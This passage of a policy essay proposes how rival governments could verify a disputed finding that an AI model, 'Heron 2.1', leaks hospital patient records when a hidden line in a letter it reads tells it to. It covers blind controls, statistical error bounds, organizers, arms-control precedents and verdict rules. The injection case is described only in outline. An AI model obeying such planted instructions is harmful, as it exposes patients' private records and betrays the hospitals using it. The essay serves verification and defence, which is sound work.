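In one example design, a neutral organizer sets up 21 systems, labeled A to U. One is the real Heron 2.1. Ten are positive controls, which send out the patient records under the attack, and ten are negative controls, which don't. Two laboratories receive the sealed attack record, the copied hospital network and access to all 21 systems.

1. Before the test, the organizer publishes a hash of the list that shows which system is which.
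2. Each laboratory runs the attack 300 times on every system and calls each result reproduced, not reproduced or undecided, under the rule that both governments agreed on beforehand.
3. Each laboratory publishes a hash of its answers, so that neither can copy the other's or change its own.
4. The laboratories reveal their answers, and the organizer opens the list.
5. If a laboratory has made more mistakes on the controls than the rules allow, its answer about Heron doesn't count.

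It is better to make the controls from Heron itself than to train open-weight models for the purpose. Those models might not write like Heron, and a laboratory that noticed one odd system among 21 would guess that it was the real one. All traffic between the laboratories and the systems can pass through a program that the organizer runs. For a negative control, the program deletes the hidden line before Heron reads the letter, so Heron can't follow it. For a positive control, the program deletes the line and then, in a fixed share of the runs, inserts the command to send the records.

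That share should sometimes be small, because a laboratory that notices records leaving in 62% of runs might overlook them in 8%. With a floor of 2% and 300 runs, a good laboratory would fail to reproduce an 8% control by chance in only about one test in a thousand. With a 5% control, it would fail by chance in about one test in nine, and the organizer would penalize good laboratories for bad luck.

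These controls check the laboratories' equipment, logs and judges, but not whether the organizer connected the laboratories to the right Heron. Confirming that still requires the developer's evidence of identity. The organizer should also block any request outside the sealed attack record. Otherwise, a laboratory could ask each system to repeat the letter and see which ones had lost the hidden line.

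### What the controls can prove

A few controls are enough to show that a laboratory isn't guessing. In the 1930s the statistician Ronald Fisher described a test for a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. She tasted eight cups, knowing that there were four of each kind. Someone who guesses has one chance in 70 of sorting them all correctly, and a laboratory that guesses has the same chance with four positive and four negative controls.

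Showing that its error rate is low takes many more. The arithmetic is the same as for a failed rerun. If a laboratory gets all *n* negative controls right, the highest false-alarm rate *f* that would still have left a 5% chance of that score is

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The table gives that figure, along with the corresponding one for a laboratory that makes a single mistake.

| Controls of one kind | Error rate still possible after no mistakes | Error rate still possible after one mistake |
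|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

The same figures apply to missed faults, using the number of positive controls. So even after a perfect score in the Heron test, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate could each still be as high as 26%, which an accused government would hardly accept.

Adding controls to one test helps less than the table suggests. If the organizer makes 59 negative controls in the same way, a laboratory that handles one correctly will probably handle them all, so the other 58 add little. It would be better for laboratories to build a record over several years. With 15 varied negative controls in each annual examination, a laboratory would face 60 in four years. If it got all of them right, its false-alarm rate would probably be below about 5%. The ten negative controls in the Heron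 test would then be needed only to check that nothing had gone wrong this time. The OPCW divides the work similarly between its proficiency tests and the controls it sends out in a real case.

### Why two laboratories are not twice as safe

If two laboratories each have a false-alarm rate of 14% and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly flag a harmless model only 2% of the time. But shared mistakes are more likely when a case is hard. In the OPCW's latest test, the regular participants failed to score on an average of 16% of the seven chemicals. If all seven had been equally difficult, two participants picked at random would both have failed on a given chemical less than 3% of the time. But nine of the 25 failed on the hardest one, so a random pair would both have failed on it 12% of the time. A disputed AI finding may well be a hard case too, so the chance that both laboratories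 are wrong about it could be higher than 2%.

Laboratories that share tools can make the same mistake. If both use an AI judge that misclassifies a certain kind of refusal as compliance, their agreement is weak evidence about Heron. They should use different judges and write their own test software, even though that is slower. If they disagree about Heron, the organizer should first compare their scores on the controls, then bring in a third laboratory that knows neither result.

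### Where to test a secret model

Laboratories can reach a commercial service such as Heron over the internet. An unreleased model is harder to test, because the developer won't send it to a rival's laboratory, and the accusing state won't trust a test on the developer's own machines.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which safety work rivals could share without helping or endangering each other. The researchers judged it easier to cooperate on research on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Joint testing can mean giving the other side privileged access to a model and the systems that test it, and either side could tamper with what it gets. The techniques testers use to draw out a model's full ability can also teach a rival how to improve its own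 models. Agreeing on a protocol exposes much less, because a protocol mostly records what both sides already know.

The ranking by Bucknall and colleagues suggests that the two governments could begin by writing the rules for a repeat test and publishing the test program, though they don't conclude that rivals should avoid joint testing. They warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly developed verification tools, and suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

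The Open Skies Treaty let member countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. It fixed the resolution of the cameras, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. A secret model could be protected in a similar way. The host state would inspect the test program, agree on what it may record, and perhaps supply some of the computers.

The repeat test could run on what Baker and colleagues call *trusted clusters*, small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. They list building these clusters among the work still to do. Their study concerns rules for AI systems that use thousands of chips, but a repeat test needs far fewer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on one or two servers with eight high-end chips each.

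In such a place, each government might pick half the machines at random from a commercial shipment, and both would search all of them. The machines would go into a locked room in a third country, with no outside connection and with guards from both sides. The developer would load the weights, and the laboratories would check them against the hash. After the test, a short results sheet would leave the room once both sides had read it. Full transcripts would stay inside, where experts from both sides could inspect them. At the end, everyone would watch a machine shred the drives. A very capable intelligence service might still get something out, so a developer would probably agree only under heavy pressure from its own government.

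A rehearsal would help. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to try out ways of checking a treaty. Washington and Beijing could rehearse the repeat test with an old open-weight model, so that neither would lose secrets if the security failed.

### The joint tests that governments have run

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing AI has to the OPCW's laboratories. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK government says Britain became its coordinator at the same time. China is not among the ten members that UK AISI (2026) lists: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

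The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test in November 2024. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Bucknall and colleagues note that the network used two existing test programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The institutes learned that small differences in method could noticeably change the results.

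In a second exercise in early 2025, the members tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered five areas, among them privacy, violent crime and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied by language, as did the agreement between AI judges and human readers. A third exercise later in 2025 tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Those failures are very close to the fault in Heron, but the members mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models.

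These were useful practice for a shared protocol. The second also suggests that Chinese and American models each need testing in both languages. But no developer was contesting a result, and no government stood to lose exports. The British and American institutes have also tested unreleased models together, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but they had the developer's cooperation, which a rival state's developer would be much less willing to give.

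### Who could organize a repeat test

The laboratories must be skilled, but blind controls can make up for some bias. Both governments have to trust the organizer to prepare the controls honestly and to keep secret which system is the real Heron.

CAISI could be one of the laboratories but not the organizer. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (November 2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports.

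To protect independence, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies not to own or govern their private evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. The rule on payment would suit governments too. The two sides in the Heron case could each pay half the cost before the test begins.

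The table rates the main candidates. The last two columns are guesses, since neither government has said publicly whom it would accept.

| Candidate | Skill | Access to models | Funding | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | High | American developers' models and any open-weight one | US government | Yes | Very unlikely |
| UK AISI | High | Some unreleased American models and any open-weight one | British government | Likely | Unlikely, since it tests Chinese models with CAISI |
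| The ten-member network | High if members pool staff | None of its own | Members pay for their own work | Likely | Unlikely while China is outside it |
| Singapore's institute | Good, with fewer staff | Mostly open-weight models | Mainly Singapore's government | Possible | Possible |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Expert readers but no laboratory | None | UN members | Unlikely | Likely |
| METR | High | American developers' models, by agreement | Mostly donations | Possible | Unlikely |
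| Concordia AI | Good | DeepSeek's models, by agreement | Includes fees from DeepSeek | Unlikely | Possible |

The UN panel has the widest membership, but its job is to summarize research, and the United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai, but the United States would probably distrust it, much as China distrusts CAISI.

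Singapore looks like the best organizer for these tests. Its institute, at Nanyang Technological University, has helped lead all three of the network's joint tests. In 2025 the country hosted a conference where American and Chinese researchers agreed on priorities for AI safety research. It also has an OPCW designated laboratory, which got an A in the latest OPCW test, so some of its officials already know how blind controls work. But the network includes the United States and not China, and Singapore trades heavily with both countries and might not want the job.

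Instead of having Singapore test Heron, each government could nominate one laboratory, perhaps CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and both would test the 21 unlabelled systems. If the host state's own laboratory got the controls right and still reproduced the attack on Heron, the minister would have stronger evidence than most neutral laboratories could give her.

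## Weighing the evidence and reaching a verdict

Even if both laboratories get their controls right and report that Heron sends out the patient records, somebody still has to turn their reports into a verdict. If the two governments wait for the results before choosing who decides and the standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be before the panel upholds a finding), each will choose whatever suits it. They need to agree on both beforehand, along with who may complain, who must prove what, the deadlines, the possible verdicts, and what follows from each.

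No two rival states have set up such a procedure for AI, but four older disputes over weapons show what can go wrong when a step is missing.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with trichothecenes, poisons that certain fungi make. Refugees had described a yellow rain falling from aircraft and handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes in some of these samples and in the blood and urine of alleged victims.

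*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes the evidence that discredited the case. In January 1982 a British government scientist looked at a sample under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. American officials said the attackers had added the pollen to help keep the poison in victims' lungs. But the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. In 1984 Meselson and others watched wild honeybees in Thailand cover an acre or more with droppings that looked just like the spots.

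The chemical evidence was also unreliable. The US Army's own laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples, and British, Swedish and French government laboratories found none in theirs. The Minnesota laboratory had handled large amounts of the same poisons for years, so traces could have contaminated its tests. According to a US military intelligence report, the Minnesota laboratory even found trichothecenes in 24 of 146 control subjects.

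A team from the State and Defense Departments spent two years rechecking the refugees' stories. In 1985 it told Washington that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government didn't publish this finding, and it repeated the charge in 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987). It had still not retracted the charge when Tucker reviewed the affair in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (2001). Tucker calls it a persisting mystery, and Meselson was not neutral, since he was a leading critic of the charge. Still, the failure of so many laboratories to confirm the poison is hard to dismiss.

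A second laboratory should have confirmed the result before Haig spoke. Afterwards, no rule obliged the United States to correct the record.

### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory, which would have pointed to a breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980, and the Soviet government replied that the victims had eaten infected meat.

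Washington relied largely on secret intelligence and emigrants' accounts, and Moscow let in no outside investigators. In the 1980s Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to Western scientists, and Meselson, the critic of the yellow rain charge, found it plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin said the military had been responsible, and Meselson led a team to the city. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. Local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the germs.

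Investigators could have produced the same map in 1980 if they had been allowed into the city. The tissue survived only because the pathologists privately decided to save it. In an AI dispute, requiring the developer to preserve the tested version would protect the evidence without relying on anyone's courage.

A third party that always believed Washington would have been right about Sverdlovsk and probably wrong about yellow rain.

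### Cuba's complaint

In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from a plane that had crossed the island the previous October. The United States replied that the pilot had used a smoke generator to show his position to a Cuban airliner below him. Cuba's mission sent the UN a technical rebuttal, *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba* (1997), and four days later Cuba asked for a formal meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention.

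The convention's members had agreed that such a meeting must open within 60 days of a request. This one opened after 56 days, and 75 member states attended, according to *Cuba BW allegations*. But they apparently had only one day for arguments. BWC States Parties' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some governments thought the meeting had left matters unresolved, while others thought holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult. In December the chairman, the British ambassador Ian Soutar, wrote that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion".

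No one had tested the evidence. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) points out that Cuba doesn't seem to have challenged the United States to prove that the plane's equipment couldn't spread insects, and that the United States didn't ask for a genetic analysis to show where the insects had come from. Cuba asked for an investigation but dropped the request after the United States opposed it. Tamayo reported that the microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas later judged Cuba's many charges of biological attack to be unfounded, though Zilinskas worked from published information and did not visit the island.

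The Trench considers the meeting a success at managing the conflict because both governments let the matter rest. That had some value for the governments, but a health minister with a contract to sign would have learned almost nothing from the meeting.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. From 2013 the United States told Russia it had broken the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that the United States gave Russia the names of the companies involved, the launcher's internal designation and the coordinates of the tests. But the United States didn't publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017.

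ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explained the charge a year later. The treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher at ranges over 500 kilometers if the missile was meant for a ship or an aircraft. Russia developed a banned weapon by testing the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at well over 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher at less than 500.

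Washington had to show that both launchers had fired the same missile, a question of identity much like that of which Heron the laboratory tested. The proof probably included intercepted signals that Washington didn't want to reveal. It reportedly showed some of this intelligence to European allies, while Russia said it had seen no definitive evidence, according to The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018). In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply by scrapping the missile or its launcher, or by shortening the missile's range in a way that others could verify (The Moscow Times' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018)).

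Russia displayed the missile's container in January 2019 and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometers. A Russian general also said that every relevant test at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed below the treaty limit. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) argued that this denial was specific enough for Washington to say exactly where it was wrong. American officials declined to attend the display, which was reasonable because a static display can't show how far a missile can fly. The United States left the treaty that August.

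The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its commission, which met over the dispute in 2016 and 2017, included only the treaty's parties. No neutral body could examine the secret flight data in confidence and publish a conclusion, as a reviewer could under tiered disclosure.

### Who may complain, and who must prove what

Any government that uses Heron, or is about to, should be able to file a complaint. The host state should also be able to request a test to rebut accusations about its model. In 2018 Georgia opened a laboratory to foreign experts after Russia accused it of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia turned down the invitation because such visits have no formal status under the convention, according to The Trench. A formal right to request a test would remove that excuse.

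A complaint should include a claim sheet and a sealed record of the attack. In June 2022 Russia sent the United States a list of questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Washington replied that the list contained no "actual questions", according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI. A claim sheet would make that argument easy to settle.

Russia then asked the UN Security Council for an investigation. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, with a report due by November 30 (United Nations, 2022). Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) notes that the convention gives a complainant no right to propose the investigators, their mandate or their deadline. The draft failed with two votes in favor, three against and ten abstentions (UN Security Council, *Threats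 to international peace and security*, 2022).

The same votes can produce opposite outcomes under different voting rules. In *The BWC*, Klotz and Sims compare a "green-light" rule, under which an investigation needs enough votes in favor to start, with a "red-light" rule, under which it goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. If each threshold were a majority of the whole Council, the vote of 2 to 3 would have blocked the investigation Russia requested under the green-light rule and allowed it under the red-light rule.

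For AI, I would choose the red-light rule, because rerunning an attack takes little effort and many governments would rather abstain than offend Washington or Beijing. The claim sheet should keep out most frivolous complaints. Neither side should choose the panel that decides the case, although each could strike a few names from a list of experts from other countries.

The accusing state has to prove what is on its claim sheet, because the host can't prove that Heron never leaks records. But the host should produce evidence that only it holds, such as version histories and server logs. It should also support any specific claim it makes, for example that the accusing state altered the log.

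OPCW investigators handled a claim of this kind in their report on a 2016 chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in Syria (OPCW (2026)). Syria's former government had denied responsibility, and the investigators considered whether someone had staged the attack to blame the government. They wrote out four scenarios, two of them staged, and tested them with chemical analyses, witness statements and more than 40,000 simulated trajectories of the gas cylinder. They found no concrete information to support the former government's position. A panel on Heron could treat each of the host's denials the same way, by writing down what the evidence should look like if that denial were true.

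The Kafr Zeita report came out more than nine years after the attack. Hospitals will replace Heron 2.1 in far less time than that, so an AI procedure needs short deadlines and a rule for what happens when someone misses one. The timetable below is a proposal.

| Day | Step | If somebody misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The complainant files the claim sheet and deposits the sealed record. | The case does not start. |
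| 2 | The developer confirms that it has preserved the tested version. | The panel may count a later loss of that version against the host. |
| 30 | The host says which parts of the claim it disputes and why. | The test goes ahead without its objections. |
| 90 | The laboratories report. | The organizer brings in a reserve laboratory. |
| 120 | The panel publishes its verdict and reasons. | It publishes the laboratories' reports without a verdict. |

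Either side could reopen the case with new evidence, but not by repeating an argument the panel has already rejected.

### How strong the evidence must be

OPCW investigators identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria if they have "reasonable grounds" to do so. They explain in their first report (OPCW, 2020) that this requires enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that someone was involved. They compare it to reasonable suspicion, and note that the International Criminal Court uses the same phrase for arrest warrants. This standard is well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction.

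The low standard fits the investigators' job, which is to establish facts for others to use. They cannot convict anyone or rule that a state has broken the treaty. The standard also doesn't guarantee a finding against the accused. The OPCW found "no reasonable grounds" to conclude that a 2017 attack blamed on the Islamic State had involved chemicals, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's newspaper report *OPCW*. Because Syria's government had reported that attack, the result probably did little to persuade it that the investigators were fair.

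The phrase "reasonable grounds" doesn't show how far the evidence exceeded the minimum. In 2020 the investigators described their conclusions about three attacks on the town of Ltamenah as the only ones they could reasonably have reached, which is a much stronger claim than reasonable suspicion. Someone who read only that phrase would miss the difference. An AI panel should therefore publish its probability estimate as well as say whether the evidence met the standard.

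The panel could order a neutral test or a temporary precaution, such as switching on Heron's email filter, on reasonable grounds. It should demand more for a verdict against the host state, perhaps a probability of 95%. Choosing the figure is a political judgment about how much doubt to accept, which no laboratory test can settle. Both sides made such a judgment in 1963, when, Daley recalls, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven.

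The health minister can set her own standard by comparing the costs of her two possible mistakes. Suppose she loses $10 million if she cancels the contract and Heron is sound, and $20 million if she signs it and Heron has the fault. If *p* is the probability of the fault, signing costs an expected 20*p* million dollars and canceling costs an expected 10(1 − *p*) million. Canceling is cheaper when *p* is above one third. So she may reasonably cancel on evidence too weak for a verdict against the host.

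### How a third party should update

To estimate *p*, the minister can imagine 1,000 models like Heron. Suppose 200 of them have the fault, which gives a starting belief, or *prior*, of 20%. Suppose also that the accusing state would report the fault in 90% of faulty models and 50% of sound ones. It would then report 180 of the 200 faulty models and 400 of the 800 sound ones. Of these 580 reports, 180 are true, so hearing one should raise her belief only to 31%.

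Now a neutral laboratory tests all 580. It detects 80% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models.

| | Faulty models | Sound models | Belief that Heron has the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accusing state reports a fault | 180 | 400 | 31% |
| The neutral test is then positive | 144 | 20 | 88% |
| The neutral test is instead negative | 36 | 380 | 9% |

The neutral test moves her much further than the accusation because its result depends far more on whether the fault exists. Blind controls can supply the test's 80% and 5%, but the accusing state's 90% and 50% are guesses, which its record can improve. If the state would report a fault only 10% of the time when none exists, its accusation alone would raise her belief to 69%, so a government gains a good deal by avoiding false accusations. A host's denial barely changes her belief. If a host would deny 95% of true reports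 and all false ones, the denial lowers her belief from 31% to 30%.

The calculation for the neutral test does not hold if the laboratory and the accusing state use the same flawed AI judge. Suppose that half of the 400 false reports arose because the judge counted refusals as compliance. The laboratory would make the same mistake on all 200 of those models. It would also raise false alarms on 5% of the other 200, or ten models. A positive result would then come from 144 faulty models and 210 sound ones, so it should raise the minister's belief only to 41%. A negative result should lower that belief to 16% instead of 9%.

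The 5% came from a test on a varied set of sound models, but the models in this dispute are there because that judge had already misjudged them. The laboratories should therefore use different judges, though Heron's mail log largely avoids the problem. Any other shared weakness, such as a faulty copy of the hospital network, creates the same problem.

### When the host refuses access

A host state may refuse to let anyone test the model. To draw an *adverse inference* is to treat that refusal as evidence that the test would have gone badly. Without this inference, a host with a faulty model can protect itself by refusing the test.

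Syria shows what a state can hide by refusing inspectors access. Its former government denied OPCW investigators access to the attack sites. After that government fell in December 2024, its successor handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and arranged 32 visits, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). Inspectors found undeclared chemical weapons, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta.

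But innocent states refuse too. Laos did not admit the UN team that investigated yellow rain, and the United States opposed an investigation of Cuba's complaint. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years before the 2003 war, which convinced many governments that it was hiding large stocks of banned weapons, but investigators found no such stocks after the invasion. An AI developer may simply fear the theft of its model weights, and its government may fear that one inspection will lead to demands for more.

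The International Court of Justice dealt with both arguments in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had killed 44 British sailors. Because only Albania controlled those waters, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, but it did not presume Albania guilty. Britain had refused to hand over certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against Britain from that refusal.

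How much the minister should infer depends on what the host turned down. Take the same 580 reports. If the accusing state demands a copy of the weights, perhaps 80% of hosts with faulty models would refuse and 50% of those with sound ones. A refusal then raises her belief from 31% to 42%. Suppose a neutral organizer instead offers a test in a jointly guarded room that the weights never leave. If 70% of the hosts with faulty models refuse this and only 10% of the others do, a refusal raises her belief to 76%. (These percentages are invented, and a few famous cases can't supply real ones.)

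When a host refuses, the organizer should therefore ask why and then make an offer that addresses the reason. The refusal should carry much weight only if the host also rejects this second offer. Even then, it should not be enough for a verdict against the host, although it may be enough for a buyer. The same rule should apply to an accusing state that won't show the host its attack record, since that state may also be protecting a secret or a weak case.

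### More than two verdicts

If a panel can answer only "true" or "false", it will have to misdescribe many cases. The following verdicts are a proposal.

| Verdict | What it means for Heron | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Heron leaks records at a rate above the agreed floor, and the severity criteria count this as serious. | The developer fixes the fault by a set date and submits the new version for a test. |
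| Confirmed under narrower conditions | Heron does this only with the email filter off. | The accusing state corrects its warning, and the developer alerts customers who run without the filter. |
| Occurred but below the threshold | The leak is real, but rarer than the floor or less severe than the criteria require. | There is no penalty. The developer checks for the fault in later versions. |
| Not confirmed | A test large enough to find the fault saw no leaks. | The accusing state withdraws its warning as publicly as it gave it. |
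| Undecided | The results fit either answer, or nobody could run the test. | The panel says which, and names anyone who withheld evidence. The case stays open. |
| Misleading | The accusing state altered its evidence or hid failed attempts. | Its later complaints need outside confirmation before the panel accepts them. |

The last verdict should need as much proof as the first, because it also accuses a government. And "not confirmed" should never imply "misleading".

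The verdict "occurred but below the threshold" covers a failure that happened but was too rare to count as reproduced. Suppose that, with the filter on, Heron leaks a record in one of 300 runs. Under the rule for reruns, the finding would be "not reproduced", even though the mail log shows that a record left. Without this verdict, the accusing state would correctly cite the log and the host would correctly cite the rule.

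Each side can still quote only half of the new verdict, so the panel should include the number in the same sentence, as in "occurred once in 300 runs, below the agreed floor of 2%". The minister may worry even so, because at that rate an attacker who planted a hundred letters would have about a 28% chance of at least one leak. The verdict would also apply to a confirmed fault that the two governments had left off their list of shared dangers.

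### Whether a verdict is worth having without enforcement

In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé asked what states would do after they caught someone breaking an arms agreement. Roberts (2001) looked to the UN Security Council, where the major powers could enforce treaties together. The Council is little help when the accusing state and the host state both have a veto.

The response to the OPCW's findings on Syria was discouraging, but the evidence behind them is still useful. In 2020 the OPCW's staff formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons for the first time, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In 2021 Syria dismissed another staff report as "fabricated" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*), and OPCW members suspended its voting rights, a mild penalty for using chemical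 weapons. When the investigators also blamed Syria for the attack on Douma, the head of the OPCW said it was up to the international community to act, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The OPCW also preserves the evidence for a UN body that prepares cases for courts, and prosecutors can use it now that Syria's government has changed.

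A verdict on an AI model could have an effect much sooner, because buyers can act on it without anyone's permission. The minister's figures give a rough idea of its value. With only the accusing state's report, she puts the probability of a fault at 31%, just below her limit of one third, so she signs the contract at an expected cost of $6.2 million. With a neutral test, she signs only if the result is negative, and her expected cost falls to about $1.6 million, mostly from faults that the test misses. The test saves her $4.6 million even if no government punishes the developer. With the flawed shared judge, she would save only about $1.3 million, because she would cancel many contracts for sound models.

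Pressure from buyers has limits. A country that depends on the host state for loans or energy may not dare to cancel its contracts, and a boycott can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If the fault could help someone build a weapon, a few lost contracts would be too weak a response.

Daley, writing about limits on AI training, recommends that states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on escalating consequences, such as closer inspection followed by suspended market access. The two governments could start smaller, by promising to publish every verdict in full, including those that go against them. Had the United States done this in the yellow rain affair, the public would have learned in 1985 that the government's own investigators could not support the charge.
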